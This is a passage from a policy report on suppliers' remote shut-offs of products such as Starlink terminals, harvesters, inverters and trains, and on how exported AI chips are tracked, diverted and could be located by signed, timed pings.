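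The cap did not stop the refinery strikes, if that was its purpose. Ukraine had made no recorded strikes for several days after Trump announced an energy ceasefire, but it resumed them on 15 October, a day after the cap began.

Nobody with the power to compel an answer has established whether American officials approved the reported Starshield disruptions in Ukraine or knew about them in advance. Nine senators from both parties put those questions to the Pentagon's inspector general and raised concerns about American staff in Ukraine during air raids, according to Anadolu Agency's *US senators seek Pentagon watchdog probe into reported Starshield disruptions in Ukraine*. The inspector general declined to investigate, told them it was a contractual matter and suggested asking the Air Force and the Space Force, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink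 disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had already pointed to Starshield's terms of service, according to Carter (2026), in *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute*.

When the United States paused its aid in March 2025, Ukraine knew who was responsible and why, but in October 2026 Ukrainian diplomats had to negotiate with a company and a government that each said the other was in charge.

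### Earlier limits on Starlink in the war

Musk switched on Starlink in Ukraine within days of the 2022 invasion. That September, Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but they lost their connection and washed ashore. Starlink coverage had never been on near the coast there. Ukraine had made an emergency request to activate it, and Musk refused, saying that he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn coverage off, but later corrected this.

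A second episode that month looks more like a withdrawal of service than a refusal to extend it. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had told an engineer to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including the Kherson region, as Ukrainian troops were advancing there. At least a hundred terminals lost their connection. Soldiers lost drone surveillance and struggled to aim long-range artillery, and an attempt to encircle a Russian position at Beryslav stalled, though Ukraine took the town in November 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong.

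In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. Later that year the Pentagon began paying for a Starlink service for Ukraine, partly to get firmer terms. In March 2025 Elon Musk promised that he would never disconnect the country.

The most precise use of remote disablement was against Russia. SpaceX does not sell to Russia, but Russian units had obtained Starlink terminals through middlemen and by late 2025 were mounting them on attack drones, which made the drones very hard to jam. Blocking these terminals was difficult because Ukrainian forces were using the same equipment a few kilometres away, so cutting service by area would have disconnected them too.

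At the end of January 2026, SpaceX made Starlink terminals over Ukraine disconnect above a certain speed, reportedly between 75 and 90 kilometres per hour. This stopped Russian drones quickly but also limited Ukrainian ones. A few days later, the company introduced a whitelist, so that only terminals registered with the Ukrainian authorities would work in the country. Soldiers registered through military channels and civilians at public service centres.

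Russian commanders lost communications along much of the front. Ukrainian forces recaptured about 200 square kilometres in five days in mid-February, mostly in the south-east, and the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thought they were probably taking advantage of the blackout. Many Ukrainian units used terminals that volunteers had bought, and the whitelist blocked some of these until someone submitted their numbers. Restoring service took a day or so because the government updated the list daily. Russians tried to get around the whitelist by paying Ukrainians to register terminals for them, and one group of Ukrainian hackers said it had set up a fake registration service and collected the details of more than 2,400 Russian terminals.

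In February, SpaceX worked with Ukraine on the list of who should be connected, and it managed to stop Russian use of its service while mostly sparing Ukrainian users. In October of the same year, it used much the same technology to impose a rule that hampered Ukraine, which had no say in the rule and no warning of it.

### Locked harvesters, inverters and trains

Soon after Russian troops occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, in 2022, they began taking farm equipment from a John Deere dealer. CNN reported on 1 May that they had taken 27 pieces worth nearly $5 million, including combine harvesters priced at $300,000 each. GPS trackers showed some of the machines travelling more than 1,100 kilometres to a village in Chechnya. When the thieves tried to start the harvesters, they found that someone had locked the machines remotely.

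CNN's account rests mainly on one unnamed local source with knowledge of the theft, and it does not identify who sent the command. The story is plausible because Deere's machines have a cellular link to the company's servers. Targeting only the stolen machines was easy because the dealer knew every machine's serial number and no customer had bought one yet. The source said the thieves had found people to work on bypassing the lock, and that the harvesters were worth money even as spare parts.

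Bypassing the lock was plausible. American farmers, annoyed that only authorised dealers could complete some repairs, had been buying cracked Deere software from eastern Europe for years. In August 2022 an Australian hacker known as Sick Codes showed how to take control of the display computer in a Deere tractor, given physical access to its circuit board. The writer Cory Doctorow objected to the lock because a company that can disable a looter's tractor can also disable any farmer's, as could a government or a criminal who gained control of the same system.

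In November 2024, householders in the United States, Britain and Pakistan found that their solar inverters, which turn a solar panel's current into mains electricity, had stopped working. A message on the screen said that the owner was not allowed to use the inverter in that country and should return it to the supplier. Deye, a Chinese company, made the inverters. An American company, Sol-Ark, had the right to sell Deye-made inverters in the United States under its own brand, and the disabled ones had reached buyers through other sellers.

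Deye said that it had not sent a command. It said the inverters automatically checked whether they were authorised for the place where they were operating, and that these were not, partly because they lacked American safety certification. That may well be true, but it makes little difference to a family that has lost power, since Deye designed the check. Deye was targeting unauthorised sellers, but the shutdowns affected their customers, many of whom had probably never heard of a distribution agreement. Reuters could not establish how many inverters were affected, and it is not clear how many owners got theirs working again.

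The Polish case took the longest to explain. In 2022 an independent workshop called SPS won a contract to overhaul electric trains that Newag, a Polish manufacturer, had built for a regional railway in Lower Silesia. SPS followed the manual, but the reassembled trains would not move. As more trains failed, the railway ran short of working ones. SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish hacking group, who spent about two months extracting and reading the software from the trains' control computers before they got one to run.

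They published their findings in December 2023. Most of the roughly 30 trains they examined had a lock of some kind. Some trains would lock if they had not run at normal speed for around ten days, as happens when a train is in a workshop. Some had the map coordinates of rival repair shops in their software. One would report a broken compressor after a certain date, although nothing was wrong with it. The hackers also found an unlocking sequence of buttons in the driver's cab.

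Newag denied installing the locks, suggested that hackers had tampered with the software, and sued both SPS and the three researchers. The researchers' case is strong, because they found similar code in trains belonging to several railways, including trains that SPS had never serviced. A lock triggered by idle time could also disable a train parked on a siding, not just one in a rival's workshop.

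### The buses in Norway

Nobody has remotely stopped a Chinese-made bus in Norway, though headlines in late 2025 could leave that impression. Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested whether anyone could. It drove two electric buses into a disused mine, where the rock blocked outside signals, and examined what each one tried to send and receive. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was an older one from the Dutch company VDL.

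Yutong could access its bus remotely for software updates and diagnostics, through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. This access reached the systems that control the battery and power supply, and Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused its access, and the Yutong bus's cameras were not connected to the internet. Yutong said it used vehicle data for maintenance and followed local law.

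This is good evidence that the manufacturer could disable the buses, but no evidence that it intended to. Almost any vehicle that takes updates over the air has the same weakness, whoever makes it, because a company that can replace the software controlling a battery can replace it with software that doesn't work. Ruter said it could isolate a bus by taking out the SIM card. It also planned to demand better security in future purchases and to delay incoming updates so that its staff could inspect them first. Norway had about 850 Yutong buses at the time, and authorities in Denmark and Britain began looking into theirs.

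### What a remote shut-off depends on

How easily a supplier can stop something depends on what the product needs from outside in order to work.

A Starlink terminal does not work without SpaceX's satellites. The network has to identify and locate each terminal to serve it, so SpaceX can refuse service based on a terminal's account, location or speed without altering the terminal. The owner's only defence is to use another network. Cloud accounts and AI models used over the internet have the same weakness.

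A bus or a harvester can run without a connection to its supplier, so the supplier has to get a command to it to disable it. The owner can block the command by removing the SIM card, but then loses updates and diagnostics. Disconnecting a stolen harvester prevents a remote lock only if the thief does it before the command arrives.

Disconnecting a product doesn't keep it running if its permission to operate must be renewed, as with the expiring tanks that Zittrain proposed. Deye's inverters seem to have worked similarly, since the company said each inverter itself checked whether it had permission to run.

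Newag's trains show that a lock can work without any connection if its conditions are written into the software in advance. But whoever wrote those conditions could not change them later without access to the train, and the evidence stayed on board, where others could find it. SpaceX, by contrast, could change its rule overnight, and outsiders still can't tell who asked for it.

| Case | Who held the power | How precise it was | Who was hit by mistake | How fast it was reversed |
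|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink near Kherson, 2022 | SpaceX, on Musk's reported order | By area | Everyone in the area | Unclear |
| Russian use of Starlink, 2026 | SpaceX, with a list from Ukraine | By individual terminal | Unregistered Ukrainian users | About a day, once registered |
| Starshield, October 2026 | SpaceX; who gave the order is disputed | By speed | Interceptor crews, if the target was strikes on Russia | Partly in a day, fully in ten |
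| Starshield, November 2026 | SpaceX, which cited a fault | By speed and area | Interceptor crews again | Still in force in mid-November |
| Melitopol harvesters, 2022 | Probably the manufacturer or dealer | By individual machine | Nobody known | Never, as far as anyone knows |
| Deye inverters, 2024 | The manufacturer | By country of use | Householders who had bought in good faith | Unclear |
| Newag trains, 2022 | Whoever wrote the software; Newag denies it | By idle time, place or date | Passengers | About two months, by hackers |
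| Yutong buses, 2025 | The manufacturer, in theory | Not used | Nobody | Not applicable |

The two cases that did the least damage to bystanders relied on lists of particular machines, the harvesters' serial numbers and Ukraine's whitelist. Speed, place and idle time are only stand-ins for what the supplier cares about. For example, a speed limit can't distinguish a drone flying to a Russian depot from one chasing a Shahed away from a power station.

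Remote connections can also fail by accident or be exploited by enemies. In July 2025 a fault in SpaceX's software took Starlink down around the world for about two and a half hours, including for Ukrainian units along the front. On the morning of the 2022 invasion, Russian hackers broke into the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service that the Ukrainian military used, and sent commands that wiped part of its modems' memory. They needed no hidden switch because the network could already send commands to every modem at once. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working, and some 5,800 German wind turbines lost their remote monitoring. Viasat, the satellite's owner, shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

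## How are exported AI chips tracked today, and how many are diverted?

An AI chip, unlike a Starlink terminal, works without a connection to its supplier. The United States therefore tracks exported chips much as it tracks exported weapons, through licences, buyers' promises and a few inspectors. Estimates of how many chips reached China without permission in 2024 range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

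### Which chips need a licence

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip does per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Chips from the next generation, Blackwell, score up to about 40,000. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for restricted destinations, and so do some slower chips with high performance for their area.

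On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to change the list of destinations that require a chip export licence. Exporters need a licence for countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, and for many others, including the Gulf states. The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS thinks chips sent there are too likely to be diverted. Exporters can sell to buyers in those five countries without a licence if the buyer has an American parent company, but they must report the sale. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

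Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company located anywhere outside the United States if its parent is Chinese. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had rewritten the same part of the regulations, and some people thought the older requirement was suspended too. On 31 May 2026, BIS said that it had not been suspended, according to Quartz (2026).

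By then Chinese-owned subsidiaries had allegedly acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). If so, much of the loss involved no fake labels or shell companies, since a seller could ship to a named buyer at its real address. The guidance also did little about chips already delivered. It let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using them until further notice, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that BIS did not define "bona fide operators".

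### Sales to China and the Gulf

The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that opened the way for H200 sales to China sets conditions beyond the laboratory tests and lists of remote users described earlier. For any one product, the computing power shipped to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders, that the chips are not for military users, and that it has described the buyer's physical security to BIS. A cloud company that receives the chips may not share the weights of models trained on them with anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

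That last condition would be very hard to enforce, because someone can carry a weights file out of a building on a disk. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) argue that once the H200s are in China, the buyer can move them and shell companies can hide who uses them, while American officials have little power to audit either. The terms do let the United States collect a 25 percent tariff, because the chips must pass through an American laboratory on their way from Taiwan.

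Oddly, under the January rule, BIS reviews a Chinese company's application for H200s case by case if the chips are for a data centre in Shanghai, but presumes refusal if they are for its data centre in Singapore.

The cap would allow China nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). Actual sales have been much smaller, partly because the Chinese government has discouraged its companies from buying. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan, 2026). At around $27,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would be about 90,000 chips.

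The United States has attached conditions to individual chip deals in the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of tens of thousands of Blackwell chips to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, provided that they met security and reporting requirements. The department did not publish the detailed terms. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as part of a 2024 deal in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion. Because both companies want to keep buying each new generation of chips, Washington has some of the leverage over them that it has over a country flying F-35s, but it has no such leverage over a reseller who plans to disappear after one deal.

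### What exporters and inspectors check

Before a sale, the exporter has to classify the chip, find out who owns the buyer, and check the parties to the deal against the government's lists of barred parties. BIS guidance from May 2025 adds warning signs specific to AI chips, such as a customer that had never bought AI chips before the October 2022 controls, or a data centre without enough electricity to run what it has ordered.

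Exporters have fewer duties after a sale. They must keep records for five years and meet any conditions in the licence. An exporter who learns that a buyer has diverted a chip must not service it. But American law does not generally require Nvidia to look for its chips, and most of them go first to server makers and distributors. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors.

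BIS's export control officers do most government checks abroad. There were about a dozen worldwide in 2025, and one covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. They check every kind of good that BIS controls, from machine tools to chemicals. In China they need the commerce ministry's agreement before visiting a site. Since 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS has been prepared to put the company on a list that makes exports to it harder, and after another 60 days to cut the company off from most American goods.

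The November 2026 rule also puts pressure on host governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing. This might do more than a few extra officers, because Malaysian customs officials, unlike American ones, can open containers in Malaysia.

### Estimates of diversion

The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security. Their central guess is that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They worked from reported deals, sellers' advertisements and similar traces, then judged how much of the trade these traces reveal. The range is wide mostly because that is hard to judge, since a smuggler who sells privately to one large customer leaves almost no traces.

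If all of these were H100s, the chip that preceded the H200 and has about the same TPP, they would have added a lot to China's computing power. Nvidia's main legal product there in 2024 was the H20, and Tang and Tran say the H200 is six times as powerful. On that basis 140,000 H100s would equal about 840,000 H20s, and analysts put legal sales of the H20 that year at roughly a million. (The comparison flatters the smuggled chips a little, because the H20 has fast memory and is better at running finished models than its TPP suggests.)

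In July 2025 the *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade to estimate that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Chinese sellers were asking about $490,000 for a rack of eight Blackwell chips, so $1 billion would buy around 16,000 chips. At that rate, about 65,000 chips would reach China each year, which is towards the lower end of the earlier range. This is a minimum, since it covers only the deals that reporters could find.

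Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its co-founder Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also asked him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his prepared statement, Huang maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly sold to companies that diverted chips (CBS News, 2026, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*). Chips can be smuggled without Nvidia knowingly selling to such companies, because a chip may change hands several times before it reaches China.

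### The main prosecutions

Prosecutors have brought cases of very different sizes. In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida who allegedly ordered about 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips through a sham property company and sent them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The next month the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, in which workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million.

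The case over Super Micro servers is much larger. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men, including a co-founder of the company, but did not charge the company. According to the indictment, a firm in Southeast Asia acted as the official buyer of about $2.5 billion worth of servers from 2024, and a logistics company repacked many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025. The men allegedly set out dummy servers for inspectors in place of machines that had already left.

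If an eight-chip server costs about $350,000, those few weeks account for roughly 12,000 chips. The full $2.5 billion would cover about 57,000, though the public allegations don't show that every server went to China. One alleged scheme could therefore make up a sizeable part of the 140,000 chips a year that Grunewald and Fist estimated, which makes the lowest figures in their range hard to believe, at least for 2025.

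### How many chips would inspectors need to check?

Random checks can find large-scale diversion with surprisingly little work. Suppose a share *d* of exported chips has been diverted, and an inspector picks chips at random from the sales records and goes to see whether each one is there. The chance that a given chip is in place is 1 − *d*. The chance that all of *n* chips are in place is (1 − *d*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of finding at least one missing is

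1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*.

If 1 percent of chips are missing, at least 299 checks are needed for a 95 percent chance of finding a missing one. When the missing fraction *d* is small, 3/*d* gives nearly the same number.

| Share of chips diverted | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If BIS checked 299 chips at random and found none missing, it could say with 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of all the chips were missing, though 1 percent of a million chips is still 10,000. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of chips, so 299 would be enough for a hundred thousand chips or for several million.

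The formula treats each chip as a separate draw, but smugglers typically divert whole shipments, so inspecting 299 chips in one legitimate data centre amounts to a single check. Suppose 200 foreign data centres hold the chips and two of them are empty fronts. Officers would have to visit 155 of the 200 to have a 95 percent chance of visiting at least one front. A dozen officers with other work to do could hardly manage that in a year.

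Advance notice is a bigger problem. The formula assumes that checking a missing chip always reveals that it is missing, but an owner who knows the inspection date can borrow chips or set out dummies with copied stickers. If the owner can hide nine in ten missing chips, a true missing share of 1 percent looks like 0.1 percent, and the chance that 299 checks find any missing chips falls from 95 percent to 26 percent. If the owner can hide all of them, no number of checks will find any. An inspector could choose serial numbers on the day and test that each chip runs, which would expose dummies that don't work but would take longer.

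Targeted checks also make the calculation invalid, as they do for Blue Lantern, because 299 clean results from a watch list don't measure diversion by companies that BIS trusts. In the Super Micro case, the official buyer was a large, regular customer, which helps a company avoid suspicion. BIS could keep most of its checks for suspicious cases and choose the rest at random. The random checks would catch fewer smugglers per visit, but they would let BIS estimate how many chips are missing.

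### Renting a chip without moving it

Even a perfect inspection would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting a chip in Jakarta and using it over the internet. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was going to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre this way.

Such deals were legal because BIS did not regard them as exports. It had concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. That position made some sense when the customer was a university running a simulation, but it makes less sense when renting is the normal way to train a large AI model.

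The November 2026 rule changed this for data centres abroad. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in another embargoed country, access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H200s or 300 of the fastest Blackwell chips, so the Jakarta deal would be several times over the threshold. If a data centre later starts renting that much computing power to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence too, even if it played no part in the original export (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

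A customer can try to stay under the threshold by splitting its work among several clusters. Tang and Tran report that members of their working group thought a job might be spread over about ten clusters, so a threshold would have to be ten times lower to catch it. BIS anticipated part of this by adding together data centres that a network links into one system. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of eight unrelated cloud companies, 5,600 in total, without crossing the threshold. This would be a poor way to train one large model, since the chips have to exchange results constantly. It would work well for answering users' questions with a finished model, because each question can go to a different cluster.

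Lower thresholds would put more ordinary customers under surveillance. To spot one customer behind many accounts, cloud companies would have to compare payment details, login times and patterns of use, including those of universities and start-ups. They already meter each customer's use for billing, which would help, but Chinese customers have reportedly used intermediaries to hide who they are.

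The rule controls the export and transfer of chips, so it seems to leave out chips that stay in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would amend the Export Control Reform Act to cover remote access. BIS would then have a clearer legal basis for requiring licences when foreigners rent those chips. The Senate has not passed the act as a separate bill.

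### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties also want a say in which chips go to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act copies the procedure for large arms sales. The Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing H200-class chips for China, Russia or several other countries, and Congress could block the sale by joint resolution. The department would have to refuse every application to export faster chips to those countries.

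The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, by 42 votes to 2, also addresses chips designed to fall just below export limits, as Nvidia's H20 was under the limits in force at the time. Any chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and reached the H200's class would face automatic refusal, so a company could not escape the ban with a new chip slightly slower than the fastest ones. American cloud companies would get easier access to friendly countries if they kept ownership and control of the chips.

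Supporters argue that a shortage of computing power is the main constraint on Chinese AI, and that the public should hear about such sales before they happen. Some also think that conditions on sales to China cannot work. Khawam quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who says that no policy can permit the sales and still be enforceable and protect national security. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compared selling the chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Khawam notes that AI companies compete with the Chinese developers who would use the chips, and this applies to Anthropic.

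David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, agreed with a social media post calling the bill an attack on the president's authority. He has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips, which bring in revenue and leave the United States some leverage, than for Huawei to take the market. That argument holds only if Chinese companies stay dependent, which Tang and Tran doubt because the H200 sales do not seem to have changed China's efforts to make its own chips. Nvidia objected to the bill early in 2026 and stood to lose billions in sales.

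Under the arms-sales procedure, members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against sales, and none has ever blocked one, because the president can veto a resolution. Khawam thinks Congress has most of its influence earlier, when the State Department consults committees in private and usually waits if a senior member objects. The bill would not by itself create that custom for chips. The automatic refusals would matter more because they need no vote.

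The bill is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. He was the last legislator whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). This version would ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months, keep the 30-day pre-sale review for other advanced chips and restrict remote access from China to chips in overseas data centres. Congress would learn the buyer's name from the review, but not where the chips are a year later. Two other bills are due to go into the same package. One, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring.

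## How can an AI chip's location be verified after export?

Serial numbers on stickers prove little, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment suggest. To locate its chips, a supplier needs a method that doesn't depend on the owner's word. The most promising one is to send the chip a message over the internet and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close to the computer that sent the message.

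### Timing a signed reply

Engineers call such a message a ping, and the method ping-based location verification. It has five steps.

1. The manufacturer stores a secret number, called a private key, in a protected part of each chip and keeps a matching public key. The chip can sign a message with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature.
2. A server at a known place, called a landmark, picks a long random number, sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
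3. The chip signs the random number and sends the signature back.
4. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.
5. The landmark converts the delay into a limit on the chip's distance.

The random number has to be new each time, or the owner could record one reply and have an ordinary computer near the landmark replay it for later checks. The landmark does all the timing, so setting the chip's clock wrong wouldn't help the owner.

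During the delay the signal has to reach the chip and return, so

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The chip is therefore at most 100 km away for each millisecond a signal takes to reach it and return.

Suppose an owner says that a chip is in Singapore, but BIS suspects that it is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A signal from a landmark in Singapore would take at least 26 ms to reach Shenzhen and return, even along a straight cable. If the chip's reply arrives within 10 ms of the landmark's request, the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the landmark, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta but not in Shenzhen.

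A smuggler might have a connection faster than ordinary fibre. Radio links and newer hollow-core fibre carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 150 km for each millisecond of the round trip. A reply from Shenzhen would need at least 17.3 ms, and a 10 ms reply would put the chip within 1,500 km. That still rules out Shenzhen and Hainan, the large Chinese island nearest to Singapore, which is almost 2,000 km away. The circle includes some reefs with Chinese garrisons, but they are unlikely sites for a data centre. Using the vacuum figure widens the circle, but the limit will hold for any future cable because no signal can travel faster.

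The delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing takes 2 ms, the chip may look 200 km farther away than it is. The landmark can safely subtract those 2 ms only if nobody can sign faster.

### What a slow reply means

If a chip takes 40 ms to reply to a server in Singapore, it is within 4,000 km of that server, an area that includes Shenzhen and much of India. It could also be a few streets from the server on a congested connection. Indirect internet routes can slow a reply too, and an owner can delay one on purpose.

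An owner can therefore make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer, unless someone has copied the key. This helps the verifier, because a smuggler wants a chip in Shenzhen to look like it is in Singapore. One fast reply is also stronger evidence than any number of slow ones, so a landmark can ping a chip every few minutes for a week and keep only the shortest delay. An honest owner's chip will probably return at least one fast reply in that time. If the shortest delay all week is 35 ms, about what ordinary traffic between Singapore and Hong Kong takes, BIS has reason to ask questions, but does not yet have proof.

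Several landmarks can narrow the area where a chip could be. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 ms and one in Bangkok within 8 ms, it must be within 1,000 km of Singapore and 800 km of Bangkok. The cities are about 1,430 km apart, so the two circles overlap mostly in southern Thailand and the sea on either side of it.

It is harder to show which side of a border a chip is on. Mainland China is only about 180 km from Taipei, so a landmark in Taipei would need a reply within 1.8 ms to show that a chip was not on the mainland, or within 1.2 ms if signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. A data centre in southern Taiwan could not reply that quickly and would need its own landmark nearby.

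*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, distinguishes finding a chip that could be anywhere from showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country. The first task needs landmarks in many places and raises problems that nobody has fully solved. The second is much easier, and IAPS thought the capability worth adding to chips as soon as possible. One landmark in Singapore could rule out a forbidden location for any chip that answered within 12 ms. That should include most chips in Singapore and peninsular Malaysia, though the test would not establish which city each chip was in.

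### GPS, declarations, inspections and fingerprints

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared pings with other location-verification methods on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It judged pings and physical inspections the most feasible.

| Method | Precision | What it relies on | Main weakness |
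|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's declaration | A street address, if true | The owner's honesty | A smuggler will lie |
| GPS | About 3 to 100 metres | Satellite signals reaching the chip | Cheap to fake; poor reception indoors |
| Phone masts and wifi | About 50 to 500 metres in cities | Nearby public transmitters | Easy to manipulate; the chip needs an antenna |
| Ping | Tens to hundreds of kilometres | The chip's key and honest landmarks | Slow replies prove little |
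| Physical inspection | The exact rack | Access to the site | Officers can visit few sites, and chips can move afterwards |
| Hardware fingerprint | None by itself | Physical differences between chips | Only small-scale tests so far |

GPS is a poor way to verify a chip's location. According to IAPS, equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal, and a chip deep inside a data centre may receive no signal at all. Using phone masts or wifi routers has similar problems, because the owner controls the chip's surroundings. IAPS considers such methods adequate for monitoring a company that dreads getting caught, but not one with a strong reason to cheat.

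BIS can cheaply require the owner of every chip to declare its location. These declarations catch honest mistakes, and prosecutors can charge owners who lie in them. But the firms that most need checking are willing to sign false declarations.

An inspector who can enter a data centre and make a chip run gets better evidence than any ping, but only for that day. CSET thinks inspections work best for following up leads from pings, which cost less per chip and scale better. It considers pings more robust than inventory software, video inspections, and mail-in inspections, in which owners send hardware away for checking.

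A signed reply to a ping proves only that the responding device holds the chip's key. Someone with physical access to the chip may be able to extract that key and put it in another device. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the chip by a hardware fingerprint instead. Manufacturing leaves small differences in the silicon of each chip, which can affect how it behaves and would be much harder for a smuggler to copy than a key.

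In "small-scale tests", their prototype recognised previously measured GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but that is weak evidence of how it would perform on millions of chips. If a method recognised 50 chips out of 50, its true error rate could still be about 6 percent, by the same arithmetic that sets the number of inspections. Even an error rate of 0.1 percent would produce 1,000 false alarms each time BIS checked a million chips. Chips also age and run at different temperatures, which may change the fingerprint. The fingerprint would also have to fit into the timed reply without much delay, since every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the distance limit.

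### How an owner could defeat a ping, and the proposed remedies

A stolen key is the most serious problem, since whoever holds it can answer from an approved city on behalf of a chip in China. Besides fingerprints, the usual remedy is to make keys harder to extract and give each chip its own, so a thief has to repeat the work for every chip. IAPS also supports a central registry of who bought each chip and where it should be. With a registry, a thief could still cheat but would have to keep up a consistent false story for every chip, which IAPS thinks would make large-scale deception impractical for almost anyone but a government.

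A relay helps a smuggler only if the verifier sets its time limits carelessly. Suppose an owner leaves a small computer in Singapore that passes each ping to a chip in Shenzhen and sends back the reply. The reply still takes at least 26 ms in ordinary fibre because the signal has to make the whole trip. But if officials noticed that ordinary traffic takes about 35 ms and treated any reply under 30 ms as proof that a chip was outside China, a smuggler with a private line running at 27 ms would pass. IAPS warns about private lines for this reason. One remedy is to base limits on the shortest physically possible reply time instead of typical traffic, though this requires more landmarks.

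Someone who controls a landmark can record a false delay. CSET proposes that an organisation certified by BIS run the landmarks. Using several landmarks would let officials compare results.

The easiest way for a smuggler to evade a location ping is not to answer it. Some honest data centres won't answer either, because they keep their machines off the internet for security. Other chips are broken, or still in boxes until a building opens. If BIS had a million exported chips on its register and 2 percent of them didn't respond for innocent reasons, a smuggler's 500 would be hard to pick out among those 20,000.

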